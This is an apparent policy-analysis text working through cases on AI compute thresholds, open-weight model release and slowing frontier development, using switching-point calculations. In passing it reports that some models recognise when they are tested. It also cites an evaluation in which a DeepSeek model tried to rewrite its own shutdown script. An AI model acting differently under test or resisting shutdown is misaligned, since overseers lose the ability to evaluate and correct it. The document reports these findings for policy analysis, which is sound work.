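The calculation also takes the minister's values as fixed. Suppose a colleague counts only the $400bn of the disaster's cost that would fall at home. If he weights the three experts equally, he would do nothing, because reporting loses slightly on average. Learning p would change his choice only if p were 20%, in which case reporting would gain him $2bn. Learning p is therefore worth $0.67bn to him and $6.33bn to her. If they have to agree on a research budget, they should discuss how much to count losses abroad before they discuss p.

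London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly general conditions, people who examine their values before choosing should expect to do better. In their example, an arborist and a baker are about to fight over a rare orange until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. The proof assumes that people don't already expect reflection to make an option look better or worse, and it doesn't account for the time spent reflecting. If a government has to decide within three months, an afternoon spent considering whose losses count may still be more useful than a study that would take a year.

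## Worked case: setting a compute threshold

Several governments have AI laws that apply only to models trained with more than a set number of calculations, called a *compute threshold*. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 calculations and California at 10^26. Experts dispute whether either threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones. The switching-point test shows which parts of that dispute would change a lawmaker's choice of rule.

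### The rules in late 2026

| Law | Compute line | Size test for heavier duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500m a year | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500m a year | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500m a year | In force from January 2027 |
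| FRONTIER Act (US federal bill) | 10^26 | Revenue and spending on AI | Introduced in July 2026 |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold poses "systemic risk", as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, and the developer then has extra duties. California's law counts compute from the first training run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) by the developer, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

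New York's legislature first paired the 10^26 compute threshold with a second test of $100m in computing costs (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). It later replaced the cost test with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). Illinois adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It is also the first state to require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

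The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create three tiers above 10^26. Every developer above that threshold would publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents to the government. A developer with more than $50m of revenue and at least $1bn of AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual audit. A developer with more than $5bn of revenue and $10bn of spending would have to retain a government-licensed verifier. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill is aimed at the three state laws and would stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind. The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

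The Senate has not agreed on what should trigger federal oversight. A 2025 bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require federal testing above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In separate talks, senators discussed a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Those talks had stalled by late September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

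### The options

Suppose a member of Congress is choosing the trigger for a federal law that requires tests and an outside audit, and wants it to work until the end of 2028. Doing nothing would leave the state laws in place, so a federal line is worth only what it adds to them. The main options are to:

- keep the line at 10^26
- raise it, say to 10^27
- lower it to the EU's 10^25
- replace it with a test of the developer's size, such as revenue or spending
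- replace it with a test of what the model can do
- combine these, for example by using compute to decide who must run tests and the results to decide who has heavier duties.

Replacing the compute threshold with one based only on revenue would exempt a rich laboratory that has nothing to sell yet, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by having no revenue floor in its lowest tier and counting spending in the others. Bommasani and colleagues also doubt that a developer's size is a good trigger.

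Tested capability is closer to what lawmakers care about, and companies already use it. By November 2025, at least 12 had published safety frameworks describing the tests and precautions they intend to use as their models improve (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, second update to the *International AI Safety Report*). But a law that relies on test results must first say who has to test. Compute is useful for that because a developer can estimate it before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes this point and adds that a 10^26 threshold would apply only to the few companies able to train such models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also cautions against relying on tests alone, because they can miss failures nobody thought to look for.

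That leaves a choice between compute lines at different heights and some combination of compute and tests.

### How well compute predicts danger

A compute threshold works only if developers can measure or report their compute reliably, if the threshold separates riskier models from safer ones, and if it continues to do so as the technology changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds problems with all three assumptions. Regulators depend on developers' own figures, and a developer might avoid the threshold by *distillation*, training a smaller model on a larger one's output.

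*Beyond Training* (2026) summarises the academic dispute. One critic argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Defenders reply that thresholds are practical as long as governments also test models and monitor them after release. *Beyond Training* itself treats compute as a useful first screen, as do Bommasani and colleagues. Much of this dispute therefore matters only if lawmakers want compute to be the sole trigger rather than a first screen.

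To find the switching point, suppose that covering one model costs $5m. A dangerous model that nobody oversees has a 0.1% chance of causing the $1,000bn disaster from the running example, so its expected damage is $1bn. Covering it removes a quarter of that, or $250m. (These numbers are illustrative.) Then

gain from covering a model = chance that it is dangerous × $250m − $5m

The gain from lowering the line to 10^25 is zero when models between 10^25 and 10^26 have a 2% chance of being dangerous. The lawmaker should lower the line if the chance is higher and leave it alone if the chance is lower.

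*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 developers will have released 165 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and 81 with more than 10^26. The difference between these medians suggests that lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would add about 84 models at a cost of $420m. An expert who thinks compute is a good guide to risk might put the chance that any given one of them is dangerous at 0.5%, which makes lowering the threshold a loss of $315m. An expert who expects small models to catch up through distillation might say 5%, which makes it a gain of $630m, so their disagreement would change the decision.

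The same 2% applies to raising the threshold. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, according to Bengio and colleagues. Kumar and Manning cite estimates that only two public models had passed 10^26 by April of that year, so a 10^27 threshold would probably have missed all of these models. The test results don't prove the models were dangerous, but they make it hard to defend a probability of danger below 2% for the largest models.

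### Computing that the line doesn't count

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and computing at the time of use have become more important sources of ability relative to the initial training run. Computing at the time of use means that a model does more calculations on a question to give a better answer. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both count reinforcement learning by the developer toward their thresholds, so a lawmaker who copies their wording doesn't need to know how much of a model's ability comes from it. According to *Beyond Training*, no law counts computing at the time of use, so expert disagreement about how much ability comes from that could change the lawmaker's choice.

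Suppose a model today typically needs 3 × 10^26 training calculations to become dangerous. A threshold of 10^26 then leaves a threefold safety margin. If extra computing at the time of use improves a model more than tripling its training calculations would, a model just under the threshold can become dangerous, and the lawmaker should lower the threshold or add tests.

Better training methods also use up the margin, because developers can reach the same ability with fewer calculations. The threshold lasts until the end of 2028, about two years, only if efficiency improves by less than 1.7-fold a year. The rate is hard for outsiders to estimate because they have to compare models of equal ability, and companies often keep their training compute secret.

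These effects multiply. If computing at the time of use is equivalent to doubling training compute, and efficiency improves 1.3-fold a year, neither would use up the margin alone, but together they would be equivalent to a 3.4-fold increase in training compute by the end of 2028.

The FRONTIER Act handles this badly. It requires a Commerce Department official to review the threshold at least every two years and to consider advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency", but allows the official only to raise it. Cheaper hardware can be a reason to raise the threshold, because it lets more developers reach 10^26. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, which would require another act of Congress. The EU's AI Office can move its threshold in either direction, as Kumar and Manning note. A lawmaker who doesn't know which kind of efficiency will matter more should want the official to have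 the same freedom.

Some dangerous models would fall below any of these thresholds. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a model trained on particular kinds of data could be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests. If experts think such models account for most of the danger, the choice of threshold hardly matters, and the government needs a separate rule for them.

### How many models and firms a line catches

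Kumar and Manning assumed that the total computing power available for AI will grow about fourfold a year, and divided it among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Their 90% range for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and 45 to 148 trained with more than 10^26. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, and cites unnamed analysts who expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

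The forecasts have known weaknesses. Kumar and Manning's data leave out many less prominent models, which biases the count downwards. The count also includes some models that will never go on sale in the EU or the United States, which biases it upwards as an estimate of how many models a law would cover.

The number of models doesn't by itself change the choice between keeping and lowering the threshold. If lowering it added 168 models instead of 84, the loss of $315m and the gain of $630m would both double, and each expert's advice would stay the same. The number matters if the regulator can examine only a limited number of models. Suppose it has staff to examine 100 by the end of 2028. At 10^25, even the bottom of the forecast range is above 100, so the regulator would need more staff or another filter whichever forecast is right. At 10^26, the range runs from well below 100 to well above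 it, so it would be worth knowing which end is more likely.

Kumar and Manning also examined a moving threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, which makes staffing easier. But a model above the threshold in 2026 could fall below it in 2028 without becoming any safer. A moving threshold suits lawmakers who think the newest models bring the new dangers, while a fixed one suits those who think a fixed level of ability is dangerous however common it becomes.

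Counting firms gives a much smaller number. SB 53 applies to only a handful, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, and *Congress moves at tech pace* puts roughly five in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Brookings also mentions a worry that the threshold creates a regulatory cliff, which could give companies a reason to stay just below it.

### What compliance costs

Good figures for the cost of complying are hard to find. The published penalties, such as the FRONTIER Act's $1m per violation per day, show only what breaking a law could cost. The Illinois audits should provide some real figures from 2028, but that is too late for a lawmaker choosing a threshold now.

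The audit cost per model depends on how many models a firm releases. If an annual audit covers the whole company and costs $20m, a firm that releases one model a year pays $20m per model, and a firm that releases eight pays $2.5m.

An expert who estimates that 1% of the models between the two lines are dangerous would lower the line only if covering a model costs less than $2.5m. If 10% of the models above 10^26 are dangerous, keeping the existing line is worthwhile as long as covering a model costs no more than $25m. So a dispute over whether the cost is $1m or $10m affects whether to lower the line, but not whether to keep the existing one.

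### Which disputes change the choice

The table summarizes these results. The switching points all depend on the illustrative numbers above, and so do any ranges for which the table names no source.

| Disputed quantity | Switching point | Range of views | Does the range include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model between 10^25 and 10^26 is dangerous | 2% (lower the line if higher) | 0.5% to 5% | Yes |
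| How much extra training the computing at the time of use is worth | 3-fold (lower the line or add tests if higher) | 2-fold to 10-fold | Yes |
| Yearly improvement in training efficiency | 1.7-fold (lower the line or add tests if higher) | 1.3-fold to 3-fold | Yes |
| Models above 10^26 by the end of 2028 | 100 (add staff or another filter if higher) | 45 to 148 (Kumar and Manning) | Yes |
| Models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 | 100 (add staff or another filter if higher) | 103 to 306 (Kumar and Manning) | No |
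| Cost per model, when deciding whether to lower the line | $2.5m (keep the line if higher) | $1m to $10m | Yes |
| Cost per model, when deciding whether to keep the line | $25m (raise the line if higher) | $1m to $10m | No |
| Chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 | None, if the danger comes from the largest models | 0.12% to 20% (the two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration) | No |

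The disputes over distillation, time of use and efficiency all partly concern whether a model below the threshold can be dangerous. A government with money for one study should therefore test a sample of models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 calculations, instead of studying each cause separately.

### How a combined rule changes the decisive dispute

So far the lawmaker has had to choose between full duties and none for models between 10^25 and 10^26. A combined rule would require their developers to run a standard test and would impose full duties only on the models it flagged. Suppose the test costs $0.5m, flags 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

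| Option | Gain if 0.5% of these models are dangerous ($m) | Gain if 5% are dangerous ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the line at 10^26 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower the line to 10^25 with full duties | −315 | +630 |
| Test models above 10^25, with full duties only for those flagged | +19 | +761 |

Both experts now give the same advice, although their estimates of the danger still differ by a factor of ten. The test would flag only about five to seven of the 84 extra models, so the regulator's limit of 100 is also less of a problem.

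The decisive dispute is now over what share of dangerous models the test catches. If it caught less than about two-thirds, the expert who says 5% would again want full duties for all the models. If it caught less than about 61%, the expert who says 0.5% would prefer to leave the line at 10^26. Catch rates this low are a serious possibility, since some models can recognise that they are being tested.

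### Why the chance of extinction hardly matters here

The best-known dispute about AI risk has little bearing on where to set the compute threshold. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics, who put the risk at 0.12%, and the concerned group, who put it at 20%, were both mostly thinking about AI far more capable than a model trained with 10^25 calculations. Every threshold on the list covers the largest models. If the extinction risk comes from those models, moving the threshold between 10^25 and 10^27 doesn't change that risk, and the lawmaker doesn't need to know how large it is to choose a threshold.

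The answer is different if smaller models could also lead to extinction. At $10m for each American life, the loss would be about $3,400,000bn. Even if the risk of extinction is 0.12%, lowering the threshold would be worth the $420m cost if it removed one five-thousandth of that risk. Both groups would then want the lower threshold, so the question to settle is whether models that small can contribute to the danger at all.

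The exact probability determines the decision when crossing the threshold triggers something much more expensive than an audit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes compute thresholds as a trigger for a pause in development. Suppose a pause cost $2,000bn and cut extinction risk by a tenth. It would be worthwhile if the risk without a pause were above about 0.6%, and the two groups' estimates fall on opposite sides of that figure.

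Experts' disagreement about when transformative AI will arrive may not matter here either. If officials can change the threshold every two years, they can respond to fast progress when they see it. The disagreement matters much more if the law fixes the threshold for a decade or only allows officials to raise it.

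## Worked case: releasing or restricting open-weight models

A government can use a compute threshold to decide which developers have to test a model, but it also has to decide whether they may publish the model's trained parameters, or weights. If they do, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download and run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through a service the developer controls.

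The question became urgent in July 2026, when Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, nearly matched leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In response, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging Washington not to restrict such models. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign.

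A government could do any of the following, or combine them:

- let developers publish weights freely
- require safety tests before publication
- delay publication, or stage it by giving vetted users access first
- bar publication of the most capable models and leave the rest alone
- allow publication and spend money on defences against misuse.

### Why release cannot be undone

Once weights are public, nobody can recall every copy. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for everyone at once, while people who have downloaded an open model may never install the fix. Even the letter's signatories accept that published weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

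Suppose a minister has to decide whether a developer may publish a new model. In this illustrative example, publication would bring society $5bn in benefits. It would also add an expected $1bn or $15bn of harm, depending on how much the model helps attackers, which nobody knows yet. Delaying publication by a year would lose $1bn of the benefits, but tests during that year would show which harm figure is right.

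| Option | Gain if the added harm is $1bn ($bn) | Gain if the added harm is $15bn ($bn) | Expected gain at even odds ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +4 | −10 | −3 |
| Wait a year, then release only if the harm is low | +3 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she thinks the low and high figures are equally likely, she should wait. If c is her confidence in the low figure, releasing now gains 14c − 10 and waiting gains 3c. Releasing now is therefore best only if c is above about 91%.

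If the minister is 80% confident in the low figure, the expected harm is $3.8bn, less than the $5bn benefit, so releasing now gains $1.2bn. Waiting gains $2.4bn, because it lets her avoid the bad case. An adviser who only compared benefits with expected harms would wrongly recommend releasing now, because that comparison leaves out the gain from keeping a choice open, which economists call *option value*.

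The 91% threshold is so high because she cannot take the model back once it is released. Suppose the same model were closed, and the developer could switch it off after a year if the tests came out badly. By then it would have done $1bn of good and, in the bad case, $3bn of harm, so a mistake would cost a net $2bn instead of $10bn. The threshold for launching at once would then fall to about 67%.

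Waiting is also useful only if the year's tests are accurate enough. At even odds, if they give the right answer less than about 79% of the time, she would do better to ban release permanently than to rely on them. An expert who expects models to behave well only when they recognise a test might therefore prefer a permanent ban to a delay.

### What an open release adds

The $1bn and $15bn are estimates of *marginal risk*, the risk that publication adds to what would exist anyway. The idea shaped the American debate in 2024. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* how much open models added to what people could already do with existing technology such as web searches, and found too little research to say. That July the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government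 to monitor the risk but not to restrict weights for the time being. Both assessed models much weaker than those of 2026.

Estimates of an open model's marginal risk depend on what experts assume about closed models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI rates closed developers' ability to limit misuse as the highest available "but currently insufficient", and open-weight developers' ability as almost none. Experts who think attackers can already trick closed models into helping them will see little added harm in an equally capable open model, while those who think monitoring stops most attackers will see a great deal. Studying how often people successfully misuse closed models could do more to settle that dispute than another test of the open model.

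Developers have begun to test marginal risk themselves. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI retrained versions of its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes before publishing the models in August 2025, and reported that the retrained versions did not reach its "high" capability threshold. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a policy of comparing each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models. Liu's *DeepSeek Publishes AI Risk Management Policy* (2026, in Chinese) describes three tiers, which the company applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

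| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the relevant safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Extra analysis against "red lines", strict mitigation and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Evidence of a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and committee approval |

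The committee has at least seven members from the company's management, security, legal and other teams, with outside experts when needed. Liu doubts whether AI companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with profit.

A rule that compares new models with existing ones becomes looser as the existing models improve. Suppose a government allows any release that adds no more than 10% to the current risk. After eight releases that each add 10%, the risk has more than doubled. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation. DeepSeek's red lines could prevent it if they stay fixed, because a model that crosses one fails however dangerous its rivals are. Two experts who agree that the next release adds little risk can therefore disagree about the rule if one of them is also considering the releases that follow.

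Developers of closed models also use the marginal risk argument. In June 2026 a US order restricted who could use two of Anthropic's closed models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic objected that the same capability was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the letter's signatories made much the same argument about open weights a month later.

### Whether safeguards survive modification

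Most safeguards on a closed model work because the developer controls access to it. The developer can monitor requests, filter answers and ban users, but can do none of this when people run an open-weight model on their own computers. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and Bengio and colleagues report that people can undo it by training the model further.

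Recent tests support that view. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that safeguards barely impeded its evaluations of two leading open-weight models (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). A joint British and American test found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from helping with offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder. In a Concordia AI evaluation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). An official who looked only at the filtered version would underestimate the danger of publishing the weights. DeepSeek's new policy accordingly requires tests without the filters and doesn't count clearance for its hosted service as clearance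 to publish the weights.

Experts can still disagree about whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model in the first place. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data protected against later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though removing it may also weaken useful abilities. Anthropic mentions promising work on training models in separable parts. In the minister's example, at even odds, such methods would change the decision from waiting to releasing now if they cut the $15bn figure to below $6bn without reducing the benefit. Since evaluators cannot yet reliably measure how well safeguards resist real attackers, the minister has little basis for assuming a cut of that size.

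### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI compared open and closed models on cybersecurity tasks. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on computer networks, it matched a closed model released just under seven months earlier. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by six to ten months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the overall gap at four to eight months, and Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year.

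The gap may not stay at four to seven months. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws.

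AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. As an example of what defenders can do with this time, the UN panel reports that developers gave selected organisations access to their most advanced models early in 2026, and that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox that April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

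How much the length of the gap matters to policy depends on how long defenders need. Suppose they need six months to fix most of the flaws that a new closed model can find. If open models trail by ten months, the government doesn't need to delay their release, but if they trail by four, a delay of two months or more would help. The dispute over the gap is therefore decisive for cyberattacks, but it matters much less for biological attacks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developing and distributing defences against an engineered virus would take years even in the best case. Nobody puts the gap at several years, so a government that accepts his argument would find a few months' delay inadequate whichever estimate of the gap is right.

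### When other countries release anyway

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. A US or UK restriction therefore may not stop an attacker from getting a capable model. This is only sometimes a reason to publish, though opponents of restrictions often treat it as decisive.

Suppose a foreign developer is about to publish a comparable model, so some of the benefit and harm from the minister's model would happen anyway. If half of each would, all the figures in her table halve and she should still wait. But users may gain from having a second model, because it adds competition or comes from a supplier they trust, whereas attackers need only one good model. If 90% of the harm would happen anyway but only half of the benefit, publishing adds $2.5bn of benefit and either $0.1bn or $1.5bn of harm,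 and she should release now in either case. The question for experts is whether a larger share of the harm than of the benefit would happen anyway. Hedlin's proposal that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority is strongest if so.

A ban on using foreign models is a different policy, one that would give up their benefits and prevent almost none of the harm from misuse. Amodei opposed barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models because the people who would misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the US government had not adopted a blanket ban and was relying on narrower measures, such as limits on government purchases.

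Governments can also act before a foreign model exists. Amodei wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, partly to hold back models that American law cannot reach. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Experts who disagree about how much chip controls slow Chinese developers will also disagree about how much time a domestic restriction gains.

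Another uncertainty is whether China will restrict its own releases. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as a sign that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. DeepSeek's policy is modest evidence that Chinese developers might hold back their most dangerous models. If they would do so only when American developers do the same, restricting American releases would have a benefit beyond its direct effect. Amodei argues that testing has to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons because they threaten China too.

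Spending on defences avoids some of this uncertainty, because better software and checks on orders of synthetic DNA protect people no matter who publishes the model. Suppose the minister allows release now and spends $1.5bn on defences that remove 80% of the added harm. She would gain $3.3bn in the good case and $0.5bn in the bad one, an average of $1.9bn at even odds, which is more than she would gain by waiting. If the defences removed less than 75% of the harm, waiting would be better. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI-enabled threats, so disagreement about their effectiveness could easily change her choice.

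### The benefits a restriction would cost

Open weights let people adapt a model without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars it can cost to train a leading one. Bengio and colleagues mention versions for minority languages and medical note-taking, and the UN panel describes uses in poorer countries, such as predicting crop yields and reading medical images. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and a foreign supplier cannot cut them off. Some safety research, including work by AISI, also requires access to the weights.

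Open-weight models can also be much cheaper than closed ones. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task at advertised prices, compared with $12.50 for a closed Anthropic model released five months earlier. Low prices also help attackers, so they raise estimates of both harm and benefit.

None of these sources estimates the benefits in dollars. In the minister's example, if a year's delay always costs a fifth of the benefit, releasing now becomes the best choice at even odds once the benefit passes $12.5bn, two and a half times the $5bn she assumed. An expert who thinks open models will transform farming and medicine could well expect a benefit that large.

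However, a rule that covers only the most capable models would leave most of these benefits alone. The relevant benefit is what the newest model adds to the open models people already have. The letter's signatories want companies to use efficient, specialised models for most jobs and save the most advanced ones for problems that need them. If companies did that, delaying the most advanced open models would sacrifice less of the benefit than banning open weights generally. Amodei calls open models without dangerous abilities "a public good", so the two sides disagree little about smaller models.

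### Agreeing about the risk and disagreeing about the policy

Experts who agree on today's marginal risk can still give opposite advice. Suppose two experts are 80% confident in the low figure. One thinks a year of testing would show whether that figure is right, and advises waiting. The other thinks the tests would reveal nothing, and advises releasing now because waiting would only lose $1bn of benefit.

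Experts who disagree about the risk can also give the same advice, for example on the testing rule. An expert who is 30% confident in the low figure expects $10.8bn of added harm, and one who is 85% confident expects $3.1bn. If both trust the tests, both advise waiting, because neither is 91% confident in the low figure.

Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree partly about defence. The signatories argue that open models help defenders find and fix weaknesses. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attack could take much less time to prepare than a vaccine. Both could be right about different threats, in which case a government could publish a model that is strong at cybersecurity sooner than one that is strong at biology. DeepSeek's separate tiers for each kind of risk would allow this.

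They also disagree about whether evidence of harm should come before or after release. The letter calls for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. For a closed model, a government could follow the letter's approach with tolerable harm, because the developer can withdraw the model after the first serious incident. If the model is open, the minister would learn from that incident that she was in the $15bn case, but a year too late to do anything about the release.

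## Worked case: slowing frontier AI development

A government can delay one model, as the minister did in the open-weight example, or it can try to slow the development of all frontier models. The second option became a serious policy question in late July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing development (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). A launch-day copy of the letter's signatory list has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), and the total later passed 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

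The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that those he had spoken to "don't want a pause". Dean Ball of OpenAI signed because he thinks the world needs a plan for slowing down, though he doesn't know whether it will ever need to use one. His colleague Leo Gao signed because he thinks companies must coordinate a slowdown to survive.

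The critics disagreed with one another even more. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter far too soft. He wrote that experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at either 2–20% or more than 90%, and that a bridge with such odds of collapse would be closed at once. Donald Trump thought the concern itself was misplaced. Asked about a slowdown on 13 September, he replied that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that critics were raising things that "won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

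Trump was responding to a stronger proposal than the letter's. Two days earlier, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down now, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had supported him.

### The options

The US government's main options are to:

- carry on, leaving the pace to the companies
- prepare now, by building the means to slow down without promising to use them
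- slow down if AI passes a set threshold
- halt frontier development in the United States
- agree limits with other countries and check that everyone keeps to them.

The White House has stayed close to the first option. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

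Amodei's position is between the third and fifth options. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants a law with speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI 2027 group, supports the fifth option. He co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lawfare describes as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence.

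### Does AI research speed up sharply?

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose AI research may "take off", meaning that AI systems improve their successors so quickly that progress speeds up sharply. A take-off brings a 10% chance of a $20,000bn disaster, which is $2,000bn of expected damage. A slowdown costs $300bn and removes 30% of that risk if rival countries slow down too. No limit can be enforced without $5bn of preparation. A threshold rule costs nothing beyond that unless there is a take-off, but the warning comes early enough in only half of cases.

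If rivals cooperate and the chance of a take-off is q, the threshold rule gains (150q − 5) billion dollars and an agreement to slow down immediately gains (600q − 305) billion dollars.

| Chance of a take-off (q) | Carry on ($bn) | Prepare, and slow at the threshold ($bn) | Agree to slow now ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | −2 | −293 |
| 30% | 0 | +40 | −125 |
| 80% | 0 | +115 | +175 |

Carrying on is best if q is below about 3%, the threshold rule is best between there and 67%, and slowing immediately is best above 67%. For most experts, this dispute therefore affects the choice between the threshold rule and an immediate agreement. If the warning came in time nine times out of ten, slowing immediately would be best only if q were above 91%, so better monitoring would make the dispute less important.

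The evidence is mixed. In an August 2026 report, the think tank Institute for Progress cites a simple METR forecast that AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Anthropic's benchmarks showed its recent models improving faster than the earlier trend, but independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no speed-up as of August. The institute adds that even full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress, because computing power could run short. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. An official who accepts his account could reasonably put q above 67%, while one who gives more weight to Epoch AI's data would probably put it lower.

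Both sides also have to concede less under the threshold rule. Someone who thinks a take-off is impossible should expect the rule never to apply. The institute similarly argues that concrete thresholds might let people with different forecasts compromise.

### Would rivals slow down, and could anyone check?

This dispute affects the choice between a national halt and an international agreement. Suppose a slowdown in one country removes only 5% of the risk. After a take-off, slowing alone would prevent $100bn of expected damage but cost $300bn, a net loss of $200bn. Slowing together would bring a net gain of $300bn. A government that has to move first should therefore slow down only if the chance that its rivals will follow is above 40%.

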